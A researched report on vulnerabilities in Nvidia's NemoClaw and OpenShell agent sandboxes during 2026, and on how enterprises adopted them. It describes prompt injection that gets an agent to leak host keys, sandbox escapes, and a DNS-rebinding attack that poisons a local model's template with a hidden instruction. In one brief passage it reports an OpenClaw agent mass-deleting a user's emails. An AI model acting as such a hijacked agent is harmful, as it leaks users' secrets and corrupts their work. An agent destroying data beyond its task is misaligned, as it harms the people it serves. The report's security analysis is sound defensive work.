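The more serious flaw exposed the host computer's environment variables, where developers often keep account keys. According to MITRE's CVE entry, *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), NemoClaw did not properly restrict these variables when it created a sandbox. An attacker who got the agent to read malicious text could make it read the variables and send them out. The attack required no password and no click from the user. Nvidia scored the flaw 8.6 and fixed it in version 0.0.18.

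The March complaint on Hacker News was about environment variables containing keys that OpenShell supplied on purpose. The April flaw was worse because the variables came from the rest of the user's computer and could include keys to services the user never meant to connect. The network policy still limited where the agent could send them. Updating stops further leaks, but anyone who ran an older version with keys in the host's environment has good reason to replace those keys.

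The other flaw was in how NemoClaw checks the web addresses users give it for services. The check is meant to stop anyone from pointing NemoClaw at private services on the user's machine or network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24231* (2026) attributes the flaw to the check letting through a block of addresses beginning with zero, which a computer can treat as referring to itself. To exploit it, an attacker had to get a crafted address into a blueprint file or a command that the user then ran. Nvidia scored the flaw 6.3, partly because it required action by the user, and fixed it in version 0.0.13. Version 0.0.18 and later therefore include both fixes.

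The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), dated 4 May, recommended updating and asked recipients to pass the warning to their subsidiaries and partners. It scored the address flaw 5.9, but the ratings in the official record work out to 6.3, so the Council's figure is probably a mistake or an older estimate.

### The bulletin of 25 August

*NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), from the Japanese security news site Security NEXT, reports 18 CVEs in Nvidia's August bulletin. Six were in OpenShell (two critical, two high and two medium), which leaves 12 in NemoClaw.

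Both critical flaws scored 9.9. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), a copy of Nvidia's record, describes a flaw that could let an attacker escape OpenShell's sandbox, run code, gain higher privileges, and read or change data. In this type of flaw, software looks for a file it needs in a place that an attacker can influence, and so may load the attacker's file instead. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) covers the other flaw, in the interface that creates sandboxes, where OpenShell's list of inputs to refuse was incomplete.

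An attacker needed some limited access before using either flaw, which was the only reason the scores were below 10. Nvidia's brief descriptions do not make clear whether a hijacked agent inside the sandbox would have had enough access. If it did, it could have used the escape flaw to reach the rest of the computer, defeating the protection that reviewers valued most.

In April, Noy Pearl of Lasso called OpenShell's isolation robust after trying to get data out. The escape flaw affected every OpenShell version up to 0.0.33, and Pearl may well have tested one of them. A failed attempt to break out of a sandbox is useful evidence that the methods tried do not work, but other methods still might.

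CVE-2026-65092, one of the two high-severity OpenShell flaws, let an attacker on Linux bypass the network policy's rules on request paths, according to Security NEXT. The attack used path traversal, in which a request seems to stay in a permitted folder but leads to another. The flaw would have made little difference to many NemoClaw users, because rules like the one for npm never checked the path. It mattered more to users who had limited the agent to one section of a site.

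OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) describes the second high-rated flaw, which let a malicious gateway make OpenShell run an attacker's commands on any operating system. The user had to take some action first, presumably connecting to that gateway. People who used only the gateway NemoClaw set up on their own machine were probably at little risk.

One of the most serious flaws in NemoClaw was in its installation process. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) attributes it to code that NemoClaw downloaded without an integrity check, which confirms that a file is the one its maker published. Someone able to tamper with the download could have run their own code on the user's computer before the user had a sandbox. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65081* (2026), from Croatia's national response team, lists a severity score of 8.1 and rates the attack as difficult to carry out.

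The table covers these flaws and nine others, but leaves out one medium-rated flaw in OpenShell and three flaws in NemoClaw. The first column omits the prefix "CVE-2026-" from each number. OpenShell and NemoClaw have separate version numbers. Some details in the table come from Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65089*, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65098*, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65096* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

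| CVE | Component | Type of flaw | Score | Affected versions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65093 | OpenShell | Sandbox escape | 9.9 | Up to 0.0.33 | Lutra Security |
| 65083 | OpenShell, sandbox creation | Incomplete list of forbidden inputs | 9.9 | Up to 0.0.33 | Lutra Security |
| 65091 | OpenShell, gateway connection | Command injection | 8.8 | Up to 0.0.33 | CERT.hr, OSV |
| 65092 | OpenShell, network policy | Path traversal | High | – | Security NEXT |
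| 65085 | OpenShell, inference proxy | Improper encoding of output | 5.2 | – | CERT.hr |
| 65081 | NemoClaw, installation | Download without an integrity check | 8.1 | Up to 0.0.21 | CERT.hr, stack.watch |
| 65084 | NemoClaw, deployment | Improper certificate validation | 8.1 | – | CERT.hr |
| 65098 | NemoClaw, remote-access helper | Weak authentication | 8.1 | Up to 0.0.4 | CERT.hr, OffSeq |
| 65105 | NemoClaw, inference setup | Missing authentication | 8.1 | Up to 0.0.25 | eSecurity Planet |
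| 65089 | NemoClaw, status and logs commands | Command injection | 7.8 | 0.0.1 to 0.0.3 | Shodan |
| 65090 | NemoClaw, NIM management | Command injection | 7.8 | 0.0.1 to at least 0.0.17 | Shodan |
| 65096 | NemoClaw, Telegram bridge | Command injection | 7.8 | – | OpenCVE |
| 65082 | NemoClaw, migration command | Code injection | 7.0 | 0.0.1 to 0.0.17 | CERT.hr, Shodan |
| 65087 | NemoClaw | Poorly protected credentials | – | – | stack.watch |

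Four of the 14 vulnerabilities are command injection flaws. The program builds a system command from text it has not checked properly, so an attacker can craft text that adds another command. Programmers have known about this mistake for decades, and standard reviews include checks for it. It appears in three separate parts of NemoClaw, which fits the other signs that Nvidia put the packaging together quickly.

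Several of the NemoClaw flaws were in parts that run on the user's computer outside the sandbox, such as the installer, so OpenShell cannot contain an attack on them. A tool that isolates an agent also adds its own privileged code to the machine, which attackers can target.

The bulletin is less alarming for people who had kept up with updates, because the newest affected NemoClaw version in the table is 0.0.25, and Nvidia had released a later one more than three months before the bulletin. But people who installed NemoClaw in April and kept running that version had no CVE warning them of these faults until late August. Users also need to check OpenShell's version number, because updating NemoClaw does not guarantee that OpenShell is past 0.0.33.

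### A web page that could change the local model

CVE-2026-65105 attracted the most press coverage, although Nvidia rated it below the two OpenShell flaws. Itach and Luz (2026) described it in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* on the day of the bulletin. Both work for Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts and permissions of software and AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), the data-security company Cyera agreed in July to buy Oasis for a reported $1 billion. Oasis therefore had a commercial reason to publicize the finding, but it also filmed the complete attack, and Nvidia accepted the underlying fault as a vulnerability.

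The flaw Oasis reported is almost certainly one of the 18 in the bulletin. Oasis's report gives its CVE number, and OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Access to NVIDIA NemoClaw Inference Service* (2026) shows that Nvidia reserved that number on 21 July, the same day as those of the two critical OpenShell flaws. The entry also appeared in public databases in the same minute as several others from the bulletin. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), from a news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, reported on 25 August that the research had no CVE number, probably because the article was published before Nvidia released it.

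The flaw came from how NemoClaw started Ollama, which some users run to host their model on their own computer. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and a program in a container often cannot reach it there. To get around this, NemoClaw made Ollama listen on all of the computer's network connections. Ollama doesn't require a password, so any device on the same local network could use it. During installation, NemoClaw displayed Ollama's location as "localhost", which normally means only the user's own machine.

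Visiting a malicious web page could also be enough to give an attacker access to Ollama. Ollama has two checks meant to stop websites from sending it commands, but it skips one when it is open to the network. Itach and Luz bypassed the other with DNS rebinding, a long-known technique that makes a browser treat a server on the user's own computer as part of the attacker's website.

Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, had already reported for the security firm NCC Group that DNS rebinding could give an attacker access to Ollama and to files on the computer. Ollama fixed that flaw in March 2024 by adding the check that NemoClaw's setting later switched off. Randolph Barr, security chief at the software company Cequence, told SiliconANGLE that none of the individual pieces were new and that the danger was in "the plumbing around" the model.

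An attacker with access to Ollama could run models on the victim's graphics card, delete them, fill the disk with new ones or learn the computer's name. Most seriously, the attacker could change the model's template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Itach and Luz altered it to add a hidden instruction to every conversation. The standing instructions that OpenClaw sends to the model would override an ordinary planted prompt, but the template is applied after them, so the hidden instruction stayed in force, even in new chats.

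In their demonstration, the researchers sent the agent a simple prompt and got a normal answer. They then opened the malicious page and sent the same prompt again, and this time the answer contained a marker they had planted. The model's name and size looked the same as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

OpenShell could not block this attack, because Ollama runs outside the sandbox. OpenShell would still have confined the agent to the files and services the user had approved, but a poisoned model could make the agent misuse those, for example by writing insecure code into a shared project. Elad Luz told SiliconANGLE that the possible damage depends more on what an AI system has permission to do than on how well it is isolated.

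That is broadly right for the agent, but the poisoned model could also do harm elsewhere. Every program that used the same copy received the hidden instruction, including any agent the user ran without a sandbox, which the sandbox around OpenClaw would not have protected.

Nvidia's score of 8.1 does not seem to reflect the poisoning. Nvidia based it on an attacker on a nearby network who can read information and disrupt the service, and rated the effect on data integrity as "none". A hidden change to the model is a failure of integrity, and Luz called it one. Rating that effect as high would raise the score to 8.8, which is still below critical. The omission matters mainly to companies that use the published description to decide how urgently to act, because "information disclosure and denial of service" does not suggest a compromised model.

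The flaw was especially bad for people who had chosen a local model to keep their data private. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that "local" describes where the model runs, while "private" describes who can reach it.

### Warnings on GitHub in March

On 31 March, about two weeks after the launch and before Oasis noticed the problem, fdzdev (2026) warned publicly in *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* that NemoClaw exposed Ollama to the local network and to DNS rebinding. The proposal included what looks like an Nvidia bug number, so someone at the company may already have recorded the fault. Oasis's main contribution was the template attack, which the proposal did not describe.

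fdzdev wanted NemoClaw to keep Ollama closed to the network. Another contributor, cv, replied that this could break local models on Linux, where the sandbox seemed to need the open connection. fdzdev agreed and limited the change to Macs. An automated review tool then flagged that Linux users would remain exposed.

On 15 April, prekshivyas (2026), in *fix(security): add authenticated reverse proxy for local Ollama*, proposed keeping Ollama closed and placing a proxy between it and the sandbox. The proxy forwards only requests that carry a secret token, which NemoClaw creates and OpenShell adds to the agent's requests. prekshivyas signed the change with an Nvidia email address. The project had closed a similar, earlier proposal in favour of another approach.

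In the exchange, developers weighed security against a feature whose failure users would notice. NemoClaw is meant to run an agent more safely, so it is fair to expect its developers to choose security early. But closing the connection at once would have stopped the sandbox from reaching local models on Linux, and some users would then have sent their prompts to a cloud service instead.

### Which version fixed it

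Nvidia and Oasis name different versions as the fix. According to eSecurity Planet, Nvidia's bulletin lists versions up to and including 0.0.25 as affected but also links the fix to 0.0.25. The site advises administrators to check that their copy contains the specific code change. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, but that Windows had no fix.

Nvidia may have fixed the flaw in stages, which would explain both version numbers. Version 0.0.25 may have introduced the token-checking proxy, and later versions may have closed the remaining gaps. One gap would have been an Ollama server already running with the open setting. The Hacker News found that NemoClaw's setup now restarts such a server with the safe setting. No source confirms this sequence, but the possibility makes 0.0.35 the safer minimum on Linux and Mac. Nvidia had moved past that version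 by mid-May, so the patch date of 25 August reported by eSecurity Planet is the date of the announcement, not the repair.

Nvidia's record describes a flaw in "NemoClaw for Linux", but Luz said that Oasis had tested the full attack on a Mac with the Firefox browser. Anyone who searched for Mac vulnerabilities could have missed the flaw.

On Windows, Ollama's exposure depends on where it runs. The Hacker News checked Nvidia's instructions and source code in August and found that Docker Desktop under WSL could reach Ollama without the proxy and without opening it to the network. But if Ollama ran as an ordinary Windows program, NemoClaw still opened it to every network connection and required no password. Luz said version 0.0.34 had added this Windows installation with a warning. GitHub's *NemoClaw v0.0.39 release* describes a change that restarts Ollama on Windows with a "reachable binding".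 Nvidia apparently left the connection open on purpose so that local models would work.

It is unclear from public sources whether Nvidia has since closed the Windows gap. The vulnerability tracker HOL, which last checked its sources on 10 October, listed no fixed version for CVE-2026-65105, even for Linux. The entry is probably incomplete, since Nvidia had named the repaired code in its bulletin.

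Windows users can avoid the exposed setup by choosing another inference option. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping Ollama closed to the network, putting a firewall and a password-checking proxy in front of it if others need access, and comparing the model's template with a known good copy. The comparison matters even after an update, because a new version of NemoClaw removes the exposure but does not necessarily repair a model that someone has already altered.

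The Hacker News noted that in August, Ollama's page about NemoClaw still told users to open the server to all network connections when running it in WSL2 or a container. Users who followed that advice could have recreated the exposure themselves.

### Official warnings and known attacks

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its warning the day after the bulletin. Its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists "multiple versions" of NemoClaw and OpenShell as vulnerable and encourages users to apply updates. It also covers flaws in other Nvidia products, including the DGX Spark, so a Spark owner might have needed separate updates for the agent software and the computer.

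The Canadian notice gives no scores and does not mention attacks. Like the Emirati one, it mostly repeats what Nvidia had announced. Government agencies issue such notices routinely, so neither is evidence that NemoClaw was widely used in either country or that officials considered it unusually dangerous.

No attack has been publicly confirmed, although the available checks cover only some of the flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation as "none" for both April flaws and for CVE-2026-65105. In May, Cybersecurity Help's *Exposure of Sensitive System Information to an Unauthorized Control Sphere* (2026) listed no public exploit for the environment-variable flaw. The latest check covers the remote-access flaw, CVE-2026-65098, for which OffSeq had found no public attack code in the main collections, no reports of exploitation and no attacks on its own sensors as of 25 November.

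Forecasts of exploitation were also low. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65105* lists a chance of about 0.3% that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called EPSS. The estimate for two of the command injection flaws was 0.7%. Low figures would be expected even if the flaws were easy to use, because attackers have less to gain from alpha software with an uncertain number of users than from a widely installed product.

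The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that nobody exploited the Ollama flaw than it would be for most other flaws. Itach and Luz designed their change so that the model would still seem normal, and a victim might mistake the agent's odd behaviour for an ordinary model error. An attack through someone's browser would also leave few traces for outside security companies to detect. It is reasonable to conclude that no large campaign took place, but a few targeted attacks could have gone unnoticed.

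### How to read the total

A project's CVE count depends on how many faults the software contains, how hard people look for them and how the maker records them. Twenty CVEs in just over five months looks like a lot for a young project, but Nvidia issues CVE numbers for its own products and chose to issue them for alpha software, including for faults that affected only the first few versions. A smaller project might have fixed the same faults without giving them numbers, which would make its record look cleaner.

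The dates suggest that this happened on a large scale in the summer. Nvidia reserved at least three of the August CVE numbers on 21 July, months after NemoClaw had moved past the affected versions, where those are known. A security team may have reviewed the earlier code and its fixes and assigned the numbers in one batch. If so, the jump from two CVEs to 20 would reflect when Nvidia assigned the numbers more than any decline in the software that summer.

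The CVE total also omits Lasso's findings, which Nvidia had ruled out of scope, although a user could lose private data that way in a fully updated sandbox. The total therefore counts only recognised departures from the intended design, and a product with a permissive design could have very few CVEs.

NemoClaw had twice as many August CVEs as OpenShell, but these counts don't show which program is safer. Both critical flaws were in OpenShell, which enforces the sandbox. For most users, one sandbox escape would matter more than several flaws in commands that an attacker could reach only with an account on the machine.

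The nature and age of the flaws are better evidence of the software's security than their number. OSV lists OpenShell's first release as affected by the gateway flaw, and the affected ranges for both critical flaws also start with the first version. Early users therefore probably relied on a sandbox that an attacker with the right access could escape. This, along with the unchecked download and the repeated command injection, supports Nvidia's early advice not to use the software in production.

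Nvidia's response was better than the number of vulnerabilities suggests, but uneven. It fixed the Ollama exposure on Linux and Mac within about two months of launch, and it disclosed even minor flaws. But it left a known exposure open on Windows to keep a feature working, and its description of the flaw omitted the worst effect. A company assessing NemoClaw in the autumn could reasonably have trusted Nvidia to keep fixing flaws, but would still have needed someone on its own staff to investigate them beyond what the bulletin said.

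## What enterprises and their suppliers said and did

Nvidia appears to be the only company that has publicly reported running NemoClaw in production. Most other corporate statements about the software came from suppliers selling their own products or services alongside it. The table gives counts of named examples and excludes opinions from Nvidia and quotations that partners supplied for launches.

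| Kind of statement | Named examples | Who made it or whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers announcing work with NemoClaw itself | 20 | 11 makers of engineering software, LangChain, the consultancy EY, six companies that host models, and DigitalOcean |
| Outsiders giving an opinion | 4 | Two analyst firms, one news outlet and one software executive |
| Companies running NemoClaw | 1 in production, 1 pilot | Nvidia and Foxconn |

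These are minimum counts, because a company can use free software without telling anyone. The first count would be much higher if it included companies that have announced work only with OpenShell, Nemotron or Agent Toolkit (Nvidia's wider collection of agent software). Press coverage often conflates these names, although OpenShell is only one part of NemoClaw, according to Nvidia's product page.

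### The five companies in talks before launch

Nvidia was courting five companies before the launch, when Ars Technica noted that it was unclear what they would gain. All five later made announcements with Nvidia, but these concerned its hardware or other parts of its agent software and did not name NemoClaw.

The March entries below come from VentureBeat. The later ones come from Nvidia's releases of 1 June and 1 December, and from Gibson's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (October 2026).

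| Company | Announced in March | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Nemotron models for its Agentforce agents, which employees would reach through Slack | – |
| Cisco | Extra security controls for OpenShell | Servers built on a new Nvidia design (December) |
| Google | Work to connect its security tools with OpenShell | Google Cloud can run Nvidia's OpenShell design (October) |
| Adobe | Creative and marketing agents built on Agent Toolkit; Adobe would "explore" OpenShell | – |
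| CrowdStrike | A design that builds its Falcon security product into agents using OpenShell | Nemotron models in its own agents (June); on Nvidia's list of OpenShell adopters (December) |

A dash does not mean the work stopped. CrowdStrike has the longest record of the five, but even that record shows only that it uses Nvidia's models and has adopted the runtime in some form.

Adobe announced a non-binding agreement with Nvidia and warned in its legal notes that the two companies might never sign a final one, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia would provide engineering expertise, early access to software and marketing support, which Adobe could receive even if none of its customers ran an agent in OpenShell.

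### What a partner's endorsement can show

At GTC, Huang listed 17 software companies that would use Agent Toolkit. VentureBeat cautioned that many were only "exploring", "evaluating" or "working with" it, which is not the same as running it for customers.

The June release was more specific and did mention NemoClaw by name. It listed Cadence, Dassault Systèmes, Siemens, Synopsys and seven smaller companies as among the first to use NemoClaw to build "autonomous AI engineers", agents that run simulations and check designs. The details describe different stages of work:

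| Company | What Nvidia said it was doing |
|---|---|
| Cadence | Using OpenShell to secure its chip-design agent |
| Dassault Systèmes | Using NemoClaw and OpenShell to turn its agent platform into a product |
| Siemens | Integrating NemoClaw and OpenShell into its circuit-design agent |
| Synopsys | Working with Nvidia to build agents for chip design |

Only the Dassault and Siemens descriptions mention NemoClaw. Nvidia claimed that such agents could cut weeks of engineering to hours, but gave no measurement from any of the 11 companies. The release ended with a notice that many of the products were at various stages and that Nvidia would offer them on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

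Before anyone can use an announced integration, the supplier has to finish it, a customer has to buy the product, and the customer's security team has to let employees switch the agent on. A project can stop at any of these steps without anyone withdrawing the announcement. Partners also have little reason to hold back praise, since a favourable quotation takes little effort and promotes them to Nvidia's customers.

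Large deployment figures can mislead for a similar reason. VentureBeat reported that IQVIA, which provides services to drug companies, had deployed more than 150 agents, with clients that included 19 of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies. That was IQVIA's total on the day it announced it was adding Nvidia's tools, so it cannot be taken as a count of agents using them.

Some partners have done more than publicly endorse Nvidia's software. In June, Nvidia reported that Red Hat was contributing code to OpenShell and that ServiceNow had used it to secure its desktop agent, Project Arc. Writing and maintaining code costs money, so this is better evidence than an endorsement that companies find the runtime useful. It is weaker evidence that they find NemoClaw useful, because a company can adopt the runtime alone.

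### Huang's "OpenClaw strategy" and Nvidia's hardware

Huang said in his GTC keynote that "every company now needs to have an OpenClaw strategy," according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026). He expected OpenClaw to become as important as Linux, HTML and Kubernetes (the standard software for managing containers). At a question session reported by Fierce Network, he added that any company could branch from the open-source code and build its own strategy on it.

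Quartz also quoted Huang in its launch report as saying "Now it's enterprise ready", although Nvidia's engineers were advising against production use. The claim about strategy is harder to test, because a company that studies OpenClaw and decides to ban it also has a strategy. Citing Google search data, Franzen (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that by the end of August public excitement had "cooled off substantially" from its March peak. Companies may have kept using OpenClaw steadily while searches fell, but the decline doesn't suggest that every company was urgently drawing up plans.

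Nvidia would profit if Huang were right, because it sells the machines that produce tokens. In a meeting with analysts that week, he predicted that every engineer would receive a budget of tokens along with a laptop, and said that "those tokens have to be manufactured".

Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) described NemoClaw as a bet that it would pair well with the DGX Spark and DGX Station. Developers would build agents on a desktop machine and later move them to the cloud or a large data centre, where they would probably need more Nvidia chips. Users could also link up to four Sparks into what Nvidia called a "desktop data center". Constellation had earlier reported a price of $3,999 for one Spark, so four would cost about $16,000 before any other equipment. In its review of the week, Constellation concluded that Nvidia's software and network of partners were the "moat" protecting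 its dominance.

VentureBeat compared Nvidia's plan to Google's strategy with Android, in which a free operating system brings users to services that make money. NemoClaw runs on a Mac and can use a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so VentureBeat went too far when it wrote that companies would need Nvidia's chips because the software "was engineered to require them". Nvidia gains more when customers also choose Nemotron and run it themselves, and the early default settings favoured Nvidia's models.

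Patience and Ashley (2026) gave the fullest outside assessment at launch, in *At GTC 2026, NVIDIA Stakes Its Claim on Autonomous Agent Infrastructure*. They work for Futurum, an advisory firm that discloses commercial relationships with many technology companies. They considered NemoClaw and OpenShell necessary for trustworthy agents but incomplete, because security has to begin when a company plans and develops an agent. They thought a company that relied on NemoClaw alone would be "underprotected". They expected NemoClaw's near-term users to be enthusiasts running agents locally.

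Patience and Ashley also wrote that the privacy router would strip personal information from prompts, using technology from Gretel, a company Nvidia had acquired. In its June release, Nvidia still used the future tense for a similar feature, writing that OpenShell on Windows "will" disguise personal information sent to cloud models. Buyers who relied on the March description could have expected a protection that was not yet available.

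They forecast, largely correctly, that Nvidia would follow its usual pattern of starting with open software and then adding services and configurations suited to its own hardware. In October, Nvidia announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a recommended combination of its processors, network hardware and software. According to Gibson, a security system called Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField network processors and stops an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Companies that want Sentry have to buy the hardware, although OpenShell remains open source.

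Some executives outside the partnership were more enthusiastic. In *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era*, Chaudhary (2026) presented the software as a turning point for companies. The article is a TechRadar opinion piece, so it is evidence of an executive's confidence in the product rather than of its use.

### The LangChain launch in July

On 8 July, Nvidia and LangChain, which makes popular open-source tools for building agents, launched a version of NemoClaw that runs LangChain's coding agent instead of OpenClaw. Nvidia's *NemoClaw for LangChain Deep Agents Code* (2026) describes an agent that works in a terminal, where it plans software changes, edits files, and runs commands and tests. The agent runs inside OpenShell and uses Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that Nvidia introduced in June.

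The launch centred on a claim about cost. LangChain had adapted its harness to Nemotron 3 Ultra without retraining the model. According to Nvidia, LangChain ran the model on its public Deep Agents benchmark and studied the records of each run to find where the model lost points. It then changed the harness's standing instructions for the model, its tool descriptions, and its middleware, the code that sits between the model and the tools.

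Nvidia's technical account works through one of these changes:

1. A test asked for the last non-empty line of a long file. The file-reading tool returned only the first 100 lines, and the model answered from those without reading further.
2. Developers added middleware that attaches a notice whenever the tool returns a full page. The notice warns that the file probably continues and explains how to request the next part.
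3. The model then passed all three tests of this type, having failed all three before.
4. Across the whole benchmark, the average rose from 94 to 96 passes out of 127.

The repair is convincing because the cause of the failure is clear. The overall gain of two tests is less certain, since results vary between runs and Nvidia gives no range around the averages.

Nvidia also showed how to automate the process. A second model proposes a change, and the software reruns the failed test several times, keeping the change only if the first model passes every time. The software then reruns the full benchmark to check for new failures. Nvidia's demonstration used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closed commercial model, to help improve the open model that Nvidia was promoting as an alternative.

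LangChain (2026) reported that Nemotron 3 Ultra, with the tuned harness, scored 0.86 at a cost of $4.48, while the "next closest performing model" cost $43.48. The companies rounded this ratio, about 9.7 to 1, to one-tenth of the cost. LangChain ran the test itself, on its own benchmark, for a product it was launching with Nvidia. Neither company identified the more expensive model or gave its score. Nvidia also claimed "business task parity" with the best closed models, without defining the term.

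If LangChain's score of 0.86 is the share of tests passed, it equals about 109 out of 127, well above the 96 in Nvidia's worked example. Other changes to the harness may account for the difference, or LangChain may have calculated its score another way.

LangChain used its benchmark to find and fix weaknesses, then reported the new score on the same benchmark. The score may also reflect overfitting, in which tuning improves results on a particular set of tests without improving the agent's work in general. In its technical account, Nvidia recommends hiding some tests from the tuning process to check for this. LangChain does not say in its announcement whether it did so, or whether the competing models had harnesses tuned for them.

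These objections affect the claim of equal quality more than the claim of lower cost, because a modest correction would not close a cost gap of nearly ten to one. Whether other companies would save as much depends on their work. Digital Applied (2026) cites a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Nemotron 3 Ultra produced 2.3 times as much output as the median comparable model. LangChain's $4.48 should already include the cost of long answers on its own tests, but long answers on another company's tasks could reduce the saving further.

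None of this tested NemoClaw's sandbox. Developers can get the tuned harness directly from LangChain without installing NemoClaw, so even wide use of the harness would be little evidence of NemoClaw's uptake. LangChain's more than 200 million monthly downloads are also of its own software.

Nvidia named four companies as customers or partners in the launch. It said Abridge, Amdocs and Box were "embedding specialized agents directly into their platforms", but did not say in that sentence that those agents ran in NemoClaw. EY was preparing to help clients adopt the NemoClaw package. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents*, grouped all four under "Early adopters", a stronger claim than Nvidia's wording supports.

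EY's statement came from Geoff Vickrey, who leads its commercial work with Nvidia. Vickrey said that clients in regulated industries wanted to move agents from isolated pilots into production, but had difficulty proving to regulators and boards that they could control them. This account is credible, since Vickrey meets many such companies, but Vickrey didn't identify any client that had overcome the difficulty with NemoClaw.

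### Nvidia's own production system and Foxconn's pilot

The best-documented use of NemoClaw is inside Nvidia. On 4 November, Nvidia described an agent that helps its engineers find faults in its large AI clusters. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and a NemoClaw agent passes it to specialist agents for hardware, failed jobs, monitoring and other areas. These agents compare evidence from different parts of the cluster and recommend what to do. The system uses OpenClaw plugins, an OpenShell sandbox and Nemotron models on Nvidia's own machines, and runs on production clusters with three types of Nvidia system.

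Nvidia began with investigations in which the agents could read information but not change it, and engineers review the evidence before they act. This avoids much of the problem critics raised on Hacker News, because an agent that only reads monitoring data cannot delete anything important. Such investigations are also a much narrower job than managing someone's email and calendar.

The system is good evidence that a company can run NemoClaw in production if it restricts the agent carefully. It is hard to generalize from this to other companies, which do not have the software's developers in-house to fix faults. Nvidia's summary of the project lists practical lessons but gives no figures for hours saved or failures avoided.

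Another apparent customer story also involves Nvidia itself, which was the first customer to use Cadence's OpenShell-secured chip-design agent to check chip designs autonomously. Huang said in March that OpenClaw was running throughout Nvidia for tasks such as writing code, but The Next Platform, which reported this, did not say how much of that use was inside NemoClaw.

Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, is the closest to an outside user. According to the June release, it was "piloting" NemoClaw for two healthcare systems, Nurabot and CoDoctor, whose agents would help with clinical reasoning, paperwork and care coordination. It was also building a factory agent that turns sensor and machine data into recommendations. Nvidia gave no results for either project.

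In March, Patience and Ashley said that corporate buyers would want independent security audits and examples of production use in regulated industries. Nvidia hinted to them that both would come very soon. By early December, no regulated company seems to have publicly reported production results with NemoClaw.

### Companies that kept OpenClaw out

The bans on OpenClaw at named companies predate NemoClaw. In February, Financial News (2026) reported that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's restriction covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative said it was meant to protect company information. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) also records a ban at Meta over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, though that entry is an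 AI-generated summary of press coverage.

Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices, Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*. Palazzolo also writes that OpenClaw had mass-deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta.

NemoClaw addresses only some of the reasons for these bans. It could block an agent from most of a company's internal network, which was part of Kakao's concern, but it would not stop an agent from deleting messages in a mailbox it had permission to manage. A security team could therefore accept that the sandbox works and still refuse to connect OpenClaw to company email.

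No company appears to have said publicly that it lifted a ban because of NemoClaw, or that it kept one after examining NemoClaw. Companies seldom announce such decisions, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Six months after the launch, however, Lin wrote that organizations were still asking OpenClaw's developers for a stronger common standard of security, safety and governance before they would fully adopt agents, so NemoClaw had evidently not met their requirements.

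Lin also named Red Hat and OpenAI as companies testing OpenClaw Enterprise, the project's own system for managing agents, which Nvidia and Red Hat helped develop. OpenAI's agents had full access to the company's codebases, and an employee described one that traces a reported bug, writes a fix and merges it. This is a more concrete account of daily use than any outside company has given for NemoClaw, but it comes from the company where OpenClaw Enterprise originated. Lin does not say whether OpenAI's agents run in OpenShell.

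## Whether OpenClaw agents are now deployed differently

Companies have disclosed little about how they run OpenClaw, so evidence of a change in practice has to come from elsewhere. Signs of change would include more agents in sandboxes, fewer OpenClaw machines that strangers can reach over the internet, and stricter defaults in OpenClaw itself. Usable numbers exist only for the machines exposed to the internet. Nobody appears to have published a count of sandboxed agents, and stricter defaults affect new installations more than old ones.

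The number of exposed machines rose steeply until at least early April 2026 and was lower by July. OpenClaw's developers also began tightening the software before NemoClaw existed. There is little evidence that NemoClaw caused either change.

### Counts of exposed machines

OpenClaw's control panel normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but some owners put the panel directly on the public internet instead. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, scans all public IPv4 addresses. Censys can recognize OpenClaw from a server's reply, for example by the title of the web page.

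Several other companies ran scans in the weeks before NemoClaw's launch. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight, and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) gives a count by Hunt.io. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's Bitdefender article *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) report two counts by SecurityScorecard.

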